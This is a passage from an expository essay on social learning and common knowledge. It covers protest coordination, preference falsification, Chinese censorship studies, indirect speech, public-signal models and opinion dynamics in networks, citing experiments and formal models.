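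That experiment ended while the correction was still under way, so van de Rijt ran a longer one online with 5,068 people. They answered seven questions with two options each, such as which of two artworks they preferred or which environmental idea was better. In a control group that saw no counts, between 31 and 41 per cent chose the less popular option. He showed another group false starting counts that gave this option about 93 per cent of the votes. Roughly half of the first hundred people chose it, but its lead shrank as the real votes came in, and the other option ended up ahead on all seven questions.

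In all these studies, "better" means what most people choose when they decide alone. That is a reasonable standard for songs, but if most people get a question of fact wrong, the same process would lead the group back to the wrong answer.

Van de Rijt did produce lasting errors in another version of the experiment, which limited what people could choose from. Each person saw only the options that two randomly selected earlier participants had chosen. If both had chosen the same option, the newcomer automatically got it too. The less popular option kept its lead on two of the seven questions because fewer and fewer people had the chance to choose the other.

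## From 2001: why known facts are kept from becoming common knowledge

Banerjee's diners look at where others are eating only because they may learn something about the food, and they don't mind eating alone. A protester does mind being alone, because the police may stand aside for thousands of people but may imprison a group of three. People who are thinking of protesting therefore have to guess what the others will do, while the others are guessing too. In this situation, a fact that everyone already knows can change what people do once it becomes common knowledge. Anyone who would lose by that change has a reason to stop the fact from becoming common knowledge, even when it is too late to keep it secret.

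### The protest game

Suppose five neighbours all want their mayor to resign, and each can either protest or stay at home. If at least three protest, the mayor resigns and each protester gains 1. If fewer do, the police arrest the protesters and each loses 3. Anyone who stays at home gets 0. Protesting is therefore worthwhile only for someone who thinks there is at least a 3/4 chance that two or more of the other four will protest.

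The neighbours have never discussed the mayor. Each thinks that any other neighbour has a 30 per cent chance of being discontented, independently of the rest, and that contented people never protest.

| What each neighbour has heard | Highest chance she can give to two or more others coming | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 | Stays at home |
| A friend has told her in secret that all five are discontented | 0 | Stays at home |
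| A speaker has said so at a meeting that all five attended | 1 | May protest |

The 0.35 is the chance that at least two of the other four are discontented. After the secret visit, each neighbour knows that all the others are discontented. But she thinks they have heard nothing, so she expects them to stay at home, as in the first row. The visit therefore makes her less willing to protest.

The announcement at the meeting makes a protest possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each neighbour leaves the meeting expecting the others to stay at home, each is right to stay at home too. They need some further reason to expect the others to protest. Common *p*-belief with *p* = 3/4 is enough for these payoffs, so they don't need certainty.

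### Why discontent stays hidden

The economist Timur Kuran studied what happens when people not only keep quiet but pretend to be content. He called this preference falsification in *Sparks and Prairie Fires* (1989) and his book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). A person who hides her opinion avoids punishment but dislikes lying. As more people speak out, punishment becomes less likely, so each person has a threshold number of others who must be protesting before she joins them.

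Suppose ten people have thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10, which is close to an example of Kuran's. The first person protests whatever the others do, but she remains alone because nobody else will join a single protester. If one of the people with a threshold of 2 has a bad week and her threshold falls to 1, she joins the first protester. Then the person who needs two protesters joins, followed by the one who needs three, and so on until nine people are protesting. A survey of their real opinions would have found almost no difference between the two cases. Kuran used this to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many who took part.

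Until such a chain starts, people see others acting content and conclude that they are. The result may be pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject a view but believe that most others accept it. Researchers have since looked for it among AI agents too. *The Naked Truth* (Duncan, 2025) illustrates pluralistic ignorance with the story of the emperor's new clothes, where each person in the crowd suspects that everyone else may be seeing something different. When a child says that the emperor is naked, they all hear together what each of them could already see.

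Kuran's protesters can join one at a time because each can count those already in the street. If all ten had to decide before anyone went out, they would have to predict each other's decisions, as the five neighbours do. The political scientist Michael Suk-Young Chwe studied how societies help people make such predictions.

### Ceremonies and advertisements

In *Rational Ritual* (2001), Chwe argued that public ceremonies create common knowledge. At a coronation, each spectator sees the new king and thousands of others watching him. She learns that they know who claims to rule and that they have seen her there. This would explain features of rituals that seem wasteful if a ritual's only purpose is to convey a message. Repeating a phrase adds no information, but it makes each listener surer that the others have taken it in. Seating people in a circle lets them see each other's faces.

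Chwe applied the same reasoning to advertising. In 1984, few people wanted a computer that nobody else would buy, because nobody would write programs for it. Apple launched the Macintosh during the Super Bowl, the final of the American football season. Ten programmes with ten million viewers each might reach as many people as one programme with a hundred million, but only viewers of the large programme know how many others have seen the advertisement. Chwe therefore expected companies to pay more per viewer for popular programmes when they sold products that people prefer to buy if others do. He found this pattern on American network television, although advertisers may also pay extra for popular programmes because they reach people who watch little else.

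If gatherings and broadcasts create common knowledge, a government that fears a protest can try to stop those gatherings and broadcasts. It may not have to change people's opinions or even stop people from expressing them.

### What Chinese censors deleted

King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, tested many researchers' assumption that censors in China removed criticism of the government. They downloaded posts before the censors could read them and checked later which had been deleted. They collected 3,674,698 posts on 85 topics from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, and analysed a random sample of 127,283. Censors read most posts by hand and made most of their deletions within a day.

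Censors deleted about 13 per cent of posts overall. The researchers had rated the topics by political sensitivity in advance, but these ratings explained little about which posts were deleted. The deletion rate was 24 per cent for the most sensitive topics and 16 per cent for the least sensitive, which included an online game.

Deletion depended on the event behind a sudden rise in the number of posts. King and colleagues found 87 such bursts and matched each to an event. They classed an event as having collective action potential if it involved an offline protest or crowd, concerned someone who had organised one before, or stirred up nationalist feeling of a kind that had led to protests. During bursts about such events, the deletion rate was on average 27 percentage points higher than at other times for the same topic. During bursts about government policy or other news, it was slightly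 lower than usual.

The researchers then compared posts for and against the government. They later made the same comparison for an event in December 2013, when President Xi Jinping queued for steamed buns at a Beijing restaurant and set off an online discussion of corruption and house prices.

| What the posts were about | Deleted if critical | Deleted if supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Protests in Inner Mongolia, bombings in Fuzhou and the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei | about 80% | about 80% |
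| The one-child policy, corruption policy and food prices | about 10% | about 10% |
| Xi's visit to the restaurant | 18% | 14% |

The small difference in the last row could easily be due to chance. Censors left up a post that called a city government shameless and greedy, and deleted one that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the government's housing policy. They also heavily censored a false rumour that iodine in salt protects against radiation, which had nothing to do with the government but had sent crowds rushing to the shops. The two exceptions were pornography and criticism of the censors, which they always deleted at a high rate.

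A passive observer can't see posts that a website blocks before publication. King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, therefore opened accounts on 100 sites and submitted 1,200 posts of their own. They randomly assigned each account posts for or against the government, about protests or about other news. Writing about any of four current collective-action events raised the chance of censorship by about 20 to 40 percentage points, but taking the government's side had no clear effect.

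They also set up their own website and asked the software company's support staff how to censor it. Software on 66 of the 100 sites held back some posts for review, apparently by matching keywords. It caught slightly more posts in favour of the government than against it, seemingly in part because people praising the fight against corruption used the word "corruption" more often. Human censors made the decisions that followed the pattern.

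The censors' pattern fits the protest game if the government can tolerate everyone knowing that everyone is unhappy, as long as nobody can count on the others to come. Deleting complaints first would make sense if the neighbours stayed at home only because they didn't know that others were discontented. But in the third row of the table, common knowledge of discontent still left each neighbour unsure whether the others would act. A post about a protest shows that some people have already acted. It also concerns the number of people in the street, which is what matters in Kuran's chain.

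King and colleagues suggest that leaving complaints up also helps the leadership learn which officials are making people angry, so that it can replace them before anyone marches. In the experiment, censorship did not clearly increase for posts about a protest in Hong Kong or about a mainly online campaign, although many people knew about both.

### Disputes over the censorship studies

In *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019) object that many of the sampled posts appeared while the government was asking the public to criticise its proposals. The government's tolerance of criticism it had requested is weak evidence of how it treats criticism it didn't want. After reanalysing the data and studying censorship directives, they defend a more cautious version of the original conclusion.

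Another objection concerns what people were criticising. *The Dilemma of Criticism* (2018) separates complaints about public services from challenges to one-party rule, and its survey asked about 60 Chinese media professionals how sensitive invented news stories would be. They expected censors to tolerate complaints about performance but block challenges to the Party, even without a risk of protest. The paper also points out that three of the four protest-related events in the 2014 experiment challenged the Party's authority, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of protest risk from the effect of challenging the Party. However, journalists' expectations about invented stories are weaker evidence of censorship than actual deletions.

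The pattern may also depend on the audience. Ji and Bowersox (2022), in *Censorship in the Semi-private Domain*, ran an experiment on the messaging service WeChat and found that censors treated criticism as harshly as calls for collective action. A complaint may be more dangerous in a group whose members know each other, because they could then organise, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Gallagher and Miller (2021), in *Who not what*, studied which users social media companies report to the government, and found that who is posting often matters more than what they post. This is consistent with Chwe's account if those users have large audiences.

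The evidence for the original claim is therefore strongest for public posts between 2011 and 2013. King and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not measure what people never dared to write, so a low deletion rate for published criticism is compatible with widespread fear.

### Hints that both sides understand

People also keep facts from becoming common knowledge in private conversation, often when both speakers prefer this. In *The logic of indirect speech*, Pinker, Nowak and Lee (2008) try to explain why people hint at bribes, threats and sexual invitations instead of stating them. Hinting takes longer and risks misunderstanding, so it must benefit the speaker in some other way.

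Their explanation starts with a driver stopped for speeding. The driver would like to bribe the police officer but doesn't know whether the officer is corrupt. Suppose a ticket costs $200, a bribe $50 and an arrest for attempted bribery $5,000.

| What the driver does | Cost with a corrupt officer | Cost with an honest officer | Average cost if half of officers are corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the ticket | 200 | 200 | 200 |
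| Offers 50 dollars openly | 50 | 5,000 | 2,525 |
| Hints that they could settle it here | 50 | 200 | 125 |

For a driver facing a ticket, openly offering the officer a bribe is better than accepting the ticket only if more than 97 per cent of officers are corrupt. Hinting at a bribe is better than accepting the ticket if any officers are corrupt, because an honest officer may understand the hint but can't prove in court what the driver meant. Lee and Pinker, in *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, argue that ordinary social life often has similar payoffs, with embarrassment or a damaged relationship in place of arrest.

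This explains why people hint to strangers whose reactions are hard to predict, and it requires only doubt about the listener, not common knowledge. But friends who hint at sex have no court to worry about, and usually neither doubts what the other meant. Pinker says in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Why is your head not exploding?*, that they can still deny common knowledge. Suppose a man invites a friend up for "Netflix and chill" and she says she is tired. She knows what he meant, and he knows she has turned him down. But she can wonder whether he thinks she missed the hint, and he can wonder whether she thinks he missed the refusal. They can go on behaving as friends because neither can be sure the other now sees the friendship differently.

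If he had asked her directly, neither could have had these doubts. Pinker and colleagues think people treat language as digital, meaning that a sentence either contains a proposition or doesn't, whereas hints come in degrees. A direct request therefore creates common knowledge between speaker and listener. They argue that such a request differs in kind from a hint, even when each person can infer the other's intentions with high confidence.

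### The butcher and the baker

In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) tested whether people notice the difference. They asked participants to imagine running a business in which they could try to work with a partner for a larger profit. In the version that the Association for Psychological Science describes in *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, the participant is a baker who can make hot dog buns. The buns are worth making only if a butcher makes hot dogs, which he does only when the price is high. The conditions differed in how the baker and the butcher learned the price.

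| How the news arrived | What was missing | Bakers who chose to coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| A messenger told the baker only | The butcher didn't know the price | About 10% |
| A messenger told both | The butcher didn't know that the baker knew | Just under half, taking this row and the next together |
| A messenger told both, and told the butcher that he would tell the baker | The butcher didn't know that the baker knew that he knew | See the row above |
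| A loudspeaker announced it to everyone | Nothing | More than in any other condition |

The price was the same however the baker heard it, so the differences must come from what bakers believed about the butcher. Thomas and colleagues conclude that people represent common knowledge as a distinct category, which lets them take a risk together.

The results clearly show that people respond to what a partner knows about their knowledge, but they give weaker support to the claim that the mind has a special category for common knowledge. Almost half of the bakers with only shared knowledge took the risk, as someone with Lederman's scepticism about the infinite list would expect. The loudspeaker may have persuaded more bakers only by making them more confident that the butcher would join in. An experiment would have to hold this confidence constant to show that the special category exists.

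### How far the idea stretches

Pinker extended the argument in his 2025 book *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows…*. He thinks people treat something as common knowledge when they notice that it is "out there", without working through the levels one by one. In the Harvard Gazette interview he describes laughter, tears and blushing as ways of creating common knowledge. Someone who blushes feels the heat in her face while others see the colour, and each side knows that the other is aware of it. He also thinks friendship consists largely of common knowledge that two people are friends.

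Pinker also applies the idea to social norms. A norm against telling racist jokes exists because everyone knows that everyone accepts it, so an unpunished public violation threatens it more than a private one. He uses this to explain online shaming, where many people join in to show that they still support the norm. The same idea leads him to defend some hypocrisy. *Steven Pinker on the games people play*, in the Washington Examiner, quotes his view that human relationships depend on keeping some shared knowledge from becoming common knowledge, although he thinks universities should do the opposite with controversial ideas.

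Maier (2025), in *Steven Pinker — the problem with ‘common knowledge’*, complains that Pinker's book leaves its central concept "impressionistic" and passes over how little philosophers and psychologists agree about it. If common knowledge is an endless list of beliefs, it is hard to see how people acquire it as effortlessly as Pinker describes, but the theorems about that list may not apply if common knowledge is only a feeling that something is out in the open. Duncan objects mainly to Pinker's anecdotes and does not challenge his thesis.

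Maier's complaint matters most for examples that have other explanations. One is Joe Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 presidential election four weeks after a disastrous debate. Polls suggest that most voters already thought him unfit and that the debate hardly changed this, so Pinker, as Maier reports, argues that the debate mattered because everyone knew that everyone else was watching. But Biden's party may also have withdrawn its support because the debate convinced its leaders that he would lose. Similarly, to join a bank run, a depositor needs only to expect that enough others will withdraw their money. Pinker concedes that social media posts aren't literally common knowledge, because each user sees a personalised feed.

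### When everyone follows a mistaken announcement

People who want to coordinate give public information more weight than its accuracy justifies, which causes problems when the information is wrong. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin worked out the consequences in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), with central banks in mind. A trader who reads a published forecast learns something about the economy and also what all the other traders have read.

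In their model, each agent chooses a number. She wants it to be close to a true value, such as next year's inflation, and also close to the average of the others' choices. Suppose she gives these two aims equal weight, so the coordination weight is one-half. She has a public signal that everyone sees and a private signal of her own, and the two are equally precise. (Precision is one divided by the variance of a signal's error.) If she cared only about the true value, she would choose the midpoint between the signals.

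Now suppose that the others put a weight *w* on the public signal. Their private errors cancel out in a large group, so their average choice is *w* times the public signal plus 1 − *w* times the true value. Her best estimate of the true value is the midpoint. Combining her two aims, she should put this weight on the public signal:

1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × [*w* + (1 − *w*) × 1/2] = 1/2 + *w*/4

If the others choose the midpoint, *w* is 1/2 and she should put a weight of 0.625 on the public signal. But the others reason in the same way, so she should expect them to use 0.625 too and raise her own weight to about 0.656. Repeating this reasoning, the weights converge to the solution of *w* = 1/2 + *w*/4, which is *w* = 2/3.

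If the published forecast is three points too high, the average choice is therefore two points too high instead of one and a half. Private errors cancel out across the group, but everyone shares the public error, and the agents' wish to coordinate increases its effect. The agents still use their private signals, so this is not a cascade. They are also better off than without the forecast. If each signal's squared error averages 1, the agents' squared error averages 0.56 with these weights, compared with 0.5 if they chose the midpoint and 1 if they had only their private signals.

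Publication can do real harm when coordination matters more and the public signal is poor. This table uses a coordination weight of three-quarters.

| Precision of the public signal, compared with a private one | Weight agents put on it | Their average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No public signal | 0 | 1.00 |
| One-eighth | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| One-half | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Equal | 0.80 | 0.68 |

An agent who cared only about accuracy would give the signal in the second row a weight of one-ninth. These agents give it one-third because they expect the others to follow it, and they end up less accurate than if nobody had published anything. Many readers took the paper as an argument for central banks to say less.

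The economist Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that the model favours openness. Making the public signal more precise can reduce welfare only if the coordination weight is above one-half and the public signal is less than one-eighth as precise as each agent's private information. He thought it implausible that a central bank's signal would be that imprecise, since central banks employ many economists to make forecasts. He also showed that a public signal at least as precise as a private one is always better than none, whatever the coordination weight.

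Svensson's bound of one-eighth applies to small improvements in the forecast, and the table shows a higher bound for the comparison with silence. With a precision between one-eighth and one-half, a slightly better forecast would help, but no forecast at all would be better still. Morris and Shin also assume that one agent's gain from being near the average is another's loss, so only accuracy counts for the group. Drivers choosing a side of the road mainly need to match each other, so a public signal would be worth far more to them than its accuracy suggests.

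## From 2003: whether repeated talk in a network corrects errors

A farmer in a cascade decides once and never learns the results of later farmers' trials. But colleagues and neighbours hear from the same people repeatedly, so someone who starts out wrong has many chances to find out. Whether she does depends on how she combines what she hears, and on whether the others tell her their beliefs or she only sees their choices.

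### Averaging and double counting

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple rule for a group that keeps talking. In each round, every agent replaces her opinion with a weighted average of the opinions she hears, usually including her own, and she never changes the weights. If *T*ᵢⱼ is the weight that agent *i* puts on agent *j*, her opinion in round *t* is

*p*ᵢ(*t*) = Σⱼ *T*ᵢⱼ *p*ⱼ(*t* − 1)

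If information can travel from every agent to every other, opinions normally converge on a single value, because the agents with the highest opinions keep averaging them with lower ones. The exceptions are groups whose opinions cycle. For example, two agents who each adopt the other's opinion and ignore their own will swap opinions forever.

Averaging once can be the right thing to do. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carol have each estimated the size of a crowd, independently and equally well. Ann and Carol both talk to Ben but not to each other, and all three give equal weight to every opinion they hear, including their own. After one round, Ben has the average of the three estimates, which is the best use of their pooled information. In the second round, Ann averages her new opinion with Ben's. But her opinion is already the average of her estimate and Ben's, and those two estimates also make up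 two-thirds of his opinion, so she counts them twice.

| Ann's opinion | Weight on her own estimate | Weight on Ben's | Weight on Carol's |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one round | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| After two rounds | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/6 |
| After many rounds | 2/7 | 3/7 | 2/7 |

All three end up with the opinion in the last row, which gives Ben's estimate 1.5 times the weight of each of the others, although it is no more accurate. A fully rational Ann would have copied Ben's opinion in the second round and kept it.

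DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call this failure to allow for repetition persuasion bias. It makes a person's influence depend on how well connected she is as well as how accurate. In an earlier paper, *A Model of Persuasion* (2000), they described people as acting as though those they listen to were a representative sample of everyone with valuable information. To avoid the bias, Ann would have to know who talks to whom and work out what each of them had already heard. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, report that Choi, Gale and Kariv found that people in three-person networks update fairly well in some situations, but do worse when they hear things repeatedly or at second hand from an uncertain source.

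Persuasion bias also makes opinions on many separate issues line up along a single dimension, such as left to right. If two towns have few links between them, differences within each town fade quickly and differences between the towns fade slowly, so on every issue the remaining disagreement is soon between the two towns.

### When a large network finds the truth

DeMarzo and colleagues found that a group of fixed size makes the best use of its evidence only if its weights satisfy an exact condition, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Golub and Jackson ask for less. They want the final opinion to get as close to the truth as one likes when the network is large enough. Each agent starts with the truth plus an independent error that is zero on average, and the final opinion is a weighted average of these starting opinions. An agent's weight in it is her influence, *s*ᵢ, which satisfies

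*s*ᵢ = Σⱼ *T*ⱼᵢ *s*ⱼ

An agent is therefore influential if influential agents listen to her. Google's original ranking of web pages uses a similar calculation.

Golub and Jackson prove that the agents' final opinion approaches the truth as their network grows if and only if the influence of the most influential agent shrinks to zero. If one agent's influence stays large, so does the effect of her error on the final opinion, however many agents join.

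A manager and her staff show how this can happen. Each member of staff splits the weight equally between his own opinion and the manager's. The manager puts half the weight on her own opinion and spreads the other half evenly over the staff. If her influence is *s*, the staff have 1 − *s* between them. Everyone, including the manager, puts a weight of one-half on her opinion, so

*s* = ½ *s* + ½ (1 − *s*) = ½

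The size of the staff doesn't appear in the equation, so the manager keeps half the total influence whether she has ten staff or ten million, and half of her error survives. If the right answer is 100, the manager starts at 140, and the staff are right on average, the group settles on 120.

| Round | Manager | Staff member who began at 80 | Staff member who began at 120 | Average of the staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
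| Start | 140 | 80 | 120 | 100 |
| 1 | 120 | 110 | 130 | 120 |
| 2 | 120 | 115 | 125 | 120 |
| 3 | 120 | 117.5 | 122.5 | 120 |
| After many rounds | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

The manager heard enough in the first round to correct her estimate almost completely. With a staff of a hundred, the plain average of all the estimates is 100.4, and if she had announced that number, everyone could have adopted it in the next round. The network had all the channels this required, but the fixed weights prevented people from making good use of them. If everyone's estimates are equally reliable, the typical error in such an organisation, however large, is a little greater than that of four people who average theirs.

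When all links run both ways and everyone weights their neighbours equally, an agent's influence is proportional to her number of neighbours. Disproportionate popularity is then the only obstacle to finding the truth. With unequal weights, the obstacle can be harder to see. Suppose that everyone else gives a newspaper editor 1 per cent of their weight, and that she gives 99 per cent of hers to herself. Her influence then satisfies *s* = 0.99*s* + 0.01(1 − *s*), so she too has half the influence. The others give her opinion little weight, but she gives theirs so little that repeated talk gradually pulls their opinions towards hers.

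Golub and Jackson identify two conditions that together rule out such cases. Small groups must not receive vastly more attention from the rest than they give, and must not confine their attention to themselves. They also find that the speed of agreement does not indicate its accuracy. The manager's staff halve their differences in every round and end up wrong. People in a huge ring who each listen to themselves and their two neighbours may take a very long time to agree, but they all have equal influence.

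These results require everyone to start with some evidence. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents*, a draft from 2016, shows that when many people start with no opinion, the weight of a piece of evidence depends on how much of the network is closer to it than to any other piece. If only Ann and Ben know anything, and 90 of 100 similarly connected people are closer to Ann than to Ben, her evidence gets roughly nine-tenths of the weight. So a network that would otherwise find the truth may use only a fraction of the available evidence. According to *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018), Ali Jadbabaie and colleagues found in 2012 that averaging works under less demanding conditions when new information keeps arriving.

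### Why rational agents can all ignore good evidence

Fully rational agents never count the same evidence twice, but working out what they would do is hard. In 2003 Douglas Gale and Shachar Kariv studied rational agents who repeatedly see their neighbours' choices. They had to use numerical methods for the more complex cases, and called the difficulty "massive even in the case of three persons".

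Under the imitation principle, an agent who can see a neighbour's last choice can expect to do at least as well as the neighbour did, because she could copy it. If Ann sees Ben, Ben sees Carol and Carol sees Ann, none of them can do better than the others for long. In Gale and Kariv's model, agents in a connected network therefore tend to settle on the same choice. That choice may still be wrong, because each agent gets only one piece of private evidence, at the start.

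*Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) studies how much agents gain by watching each other. Every agent gets a new private signal in every period, so each could eventually learn the truth alone. Agents also see everyone's past choices, but not each other's signals.

In one version, the group is very large and each signal is very weak, but pooling one period's signals would identify the right choice 84 per cent of the time. In the first period, each agent follows her own signal and is right barely more than half the time, but the majority is right about 79 per cent of the time. From the second period on, this majority is much stronger evidence than an agent's own signals, so everyone follows it.

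| Period | Chance of choosing rightly if agents share their signals | Chance if they see only each other's choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | just over 50% |
| 2 | 92% | 79% |
| 4 | 98% | 79% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 79% |

The agents go on receiving useful evidence, but for a long time none of it affects what they do.

A wrong consensus lasts because of how agents interpret the absence of dissent. To dissent, an agent needs private evidence strong enough to outweigh everyone else's choices. If nobody dissents in a given period, each agent learns that nobody else's evidence was that strong. This slightly supports the consensus, so an agent needs stronger evidence to dissent in the next period. Meanwhile, everyone's private signals increasingly favour the right choice. Harel and colleagues prove that if a wrong consensus has lasted long enough, almost certainly every agent's own evidence strongly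 favours the right choice but is still too weak to make her dissent.

They call this rational groupthink. Unlike in pluralistic ignorance, nobody is hiding an opinion. Each agent sincerely believes the consensus after taking account of the others' choices. It also differs from a wrong cascade, where some agents' evidence supports the wrong choice, because here no agent's evidence does. The error would end if everyone disclosed their signals in a single round.

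Even without such a round, the consensus eventually breaks because agents keep receiving signals. But with normally distributed signals, a group of any size whose members see only each other's choices will in the long run make mistakes more often than four agents who share their signals.

### Why a bigger network doesn't learn faster

In rational groupthink everyone watches everyone, and people care only about the present period. Huang, Strack and Tamuz (2021), in *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks*, show that neither assumption is essential. Their result covers every network in which information can get from each agent to every other. It also covers patient agents, who may make what looks like a worse choice to learn from their neighbours' reactions.

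In the long run, an agent's chance of error shrinks roughly like *e*^(−*rt*), where *t* is the number of periods and *r* is the speed of learning. If *n* agents share their signals, they learn *n* times as fast as one agent alone. If they see only their neighbours' choices, *r* cannot exceed a limit set by the strongest signal any agent can receive.

Suppose each signal is right 90 per cent of the time. An agent alone learns at a speed of about 0.51. The limit is twice the natural logarithm of the odds, 2 × ln 9, or about 4.4, which is less than nine times the speed of one agent alone. A thousand agents who watch each other therefore learn no faster than ten who share their signals, and at least 99 per cent of the information in the thousand agents' signals is lost.

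The proof starts from the imitation principle, which implies that all agents in the network learn at the same speed. Suppose this speed were above the limit. The choices an agent sees would soon be such strong evidence that nothing in her own signals could outweigh them, so she and everyone else would ignore their own signals. Their choices would then contain no new information, and the evidence from those choices couldn't keep growing as fast as the supposed speed requires.

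Huang and colleagues compare this with a paradox about market prices that Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described in 1980. Much the same difficulty troubled Milgrom and Stokey.

A limit on long-run speed might be a poor guide to the first few periods, so Huang and colleagues also calculated exact error rates for short-sighted agents in a line, each of whom sees the two people next to her. In each of the first ten periods, these agents had a higher error rate than five people sharing their signals, however long the line was.

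Harel and colleagues note that in models by Jadbabaie and others, naive agents who keep receiving signals use them efficiently, and attribute the difference from their own rational agents to the assumptions about rationality. But the naive agents tell each other their beliefs, whereas the rational agents see only each other's choices from a short list. Rational agents who could announce exact beliefs would do much better, as the conversations of Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis suggest, so the comparison doesn't show that naive agents learn better than rational ones.

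### When fewer links help

In all these models, agents receive evidence no matter what they do. But scientists and doctors get evidence only about the theories and treatments they try. In papers from 2007 and 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman argued that this can make it dangerous for a community to share results too well.

Suppose four doctors know that an old treatment cures 50 per cent of patients and that a new one cures either 60 or 40 per cent. The new treatment is in fact better, and each doctor starts out 55 per cent confident that it is. In each round, every doctor gives one patient whichever treatment she thinks is better.

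If the doctors share every result, there is a 38 per cent chance that an unlucky run makes them all give up the new treatment. Nobody then tests it again, so the mistake is permanent. If they work separately, each doctor has a two-thirds chance of giving it up, but the chance that all four do is only 20 per cent. In the other 80 per cent of cases, at least one doctor carries on and eventually has overwhelming evidence for the new treatment. The others benefit only if they hear about it, so a community needs some links, though not necessarily many.

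Zollman simulated larger communities of this kind. When everyone saw everyone else's results, the community agreed sooner but settled on the worse option more often than when its members were arranged in a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results. He suggested research on stomach ulcers as a real case. After a large study in 1954 failed to find bacteria in the stomach, researchers largely dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and took about thirty years to return to it.

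In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tried a wider range of conditions and found the effect only when there were few researchers, small studies and two options that were almost equally good. Otherwise the densely linked community is about as reliable and reaches an answer sooner. For example, if each of the four doctors treated a hundred patients per round instead of one, they would wrongly drop the new treatment less than once in 10,000 times, even if they shared every result. The argument for fewer links therefore depends on evidence being scarce, and larger studies would solve the same problem.

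Dense networks can also do harm by leading people to double-count evidence. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) examines people who decide once, in order, and treat all the earlier choices they see as independent. The more links there are, the more often they count the first few people's evidence. In an experiment, seeing others' choices improved accuracy twice as much in sparse networks as in dense ones. With DeGroot's repeated averaging, density makes no difference in large networks, so advice about how many links a network should have depends on whether people can revise their opinions.

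### Which rule people follow

Arun Chandrasekhar, Horacio Larreguy and Juan Pablo Xandri tested whether people reason more like DeGroot's agents or like rational ones. In an experiment published in 2020, they put 665 people from 19 Indian villages and 350 students in Mexico City into networks of seven. Each person got one private clue about which of two possibilities was true, and the clue had a five in seven chance of being right. They then guessed repeatedly, seeing their neighbours' previous guesses each time.

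Following the majority and updating rationally lead to different predictions for tightly knit groups. Suppose four friends all see each other, and each also sees one outsider. If all four start with the wrong guess and follow the majority of what they see, they will repeat it for ever, because each person's three friends always outvote the outsider. A rational person realises that her friends are partly repeating what they got from her, and she learns more from an outsider's change of mind.

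Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri estimated that about 10 per cent of the villagers reasoned rationally, compared with about half of the students. Averaging better described how the rest reasoned. The students were also playing an unfamiliar game with strangers, so the gap probably has more to do with education than with the setting, but two samples are too few to establish this.

### When telling everyone reduces learning

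Both averagers and rational agents can learn only from conversations that take place. On 8 November 2016, the Indian government announced that all 500- and 1,000-rupee notes, 86 per cent of the currency by value, would cease to be legal tender that night. People had until the end of the year to deposit them. The government changed the detailed rules more than fifty times in seven weeks, and many people were confused. In one survey of villagers, 15 per cent wrongly believed that the 10-rupee coin was also being withdrawn.

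Banerjee, Breza and colleagues (2023), in *When Less Is More*, used this confusion to test how best to spread information. In the last days before the deadline, they distributed pamphlets explaining the official rules in 225 villages in the state of Odisha. In some villages every household in the chosen hamlet got one, and in others only five households did, picked because their neighbours had named them as good at spreading news. The researchers also varied whether the hamlet knew who had received a pamphlet. To make this common knowledge in some hamlets, they told every household in writing who the recipients were.

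Three days later, the researchers asked people how many others they had discussed the subject with and tested them on 34 facts about the rules. They also offered each person a choice between an old 500-rupee note and a promise of 200 rupees, to be paid a few days later in valid notes or lentils. The old note was the better choice because people could still deposit it, and the bank was typically a twenty-minute walk away. Most of those who turned it down thought the deadline had passed.

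| Who got a pamphlet | Whether the hamlet knew who had one | People each person talked to about it | Facts known | Chose the 500-rupee note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five households | No | 0.63 | 56.6% | 5.9% |
| Five households | Yes | 1.27 | 59.7% | 10.7% |
| Every household | No | 1.34 | 59.4% | 12.7% |
| Every household | Yes | 0.49 | 57.5% | 6.6% |

When only five households had pamphlets, telling everyone which households had them doubled the amount of conversation. When every household had one, making this common knowledge cut conversation by almost two-thirds and halved the share of people who chose the note. The differences in knowledge are small, and the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

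Banerjee and colleagues think people worried about how a question would look. Someone who asks about the rules when everybody knows she has the pamphlet reveals that she didn't understand it, but when only five named households have one, nobody expects anyone else to know the answer. If people talked only to get information, the last row should show more conversation than the third, since everyone knows that any neighbour can help.

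Two further results fit this explanation. When the pamphlets listed only two facts, common knowledge that every household had a pamphlet reduced the number of people each person talked to by 1.4. When they listed 24 facts, the reduction was only about 0.3, presumably because failing to understand a long list is less embarrassing. The reduction was also larger among people likely to know the rules well, as one would expect if asking had become a sign of ignorance. This second result is weaker, because the researchers had to predict people's knowledge from characteristics such as age and occupation, which explained only 18 per cent of the variation in knowledge.

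The study was also rushed. Field teams went to the wrong hamlet in 16 villages, although correcting for this barely changed the results.

### Why people don't ask

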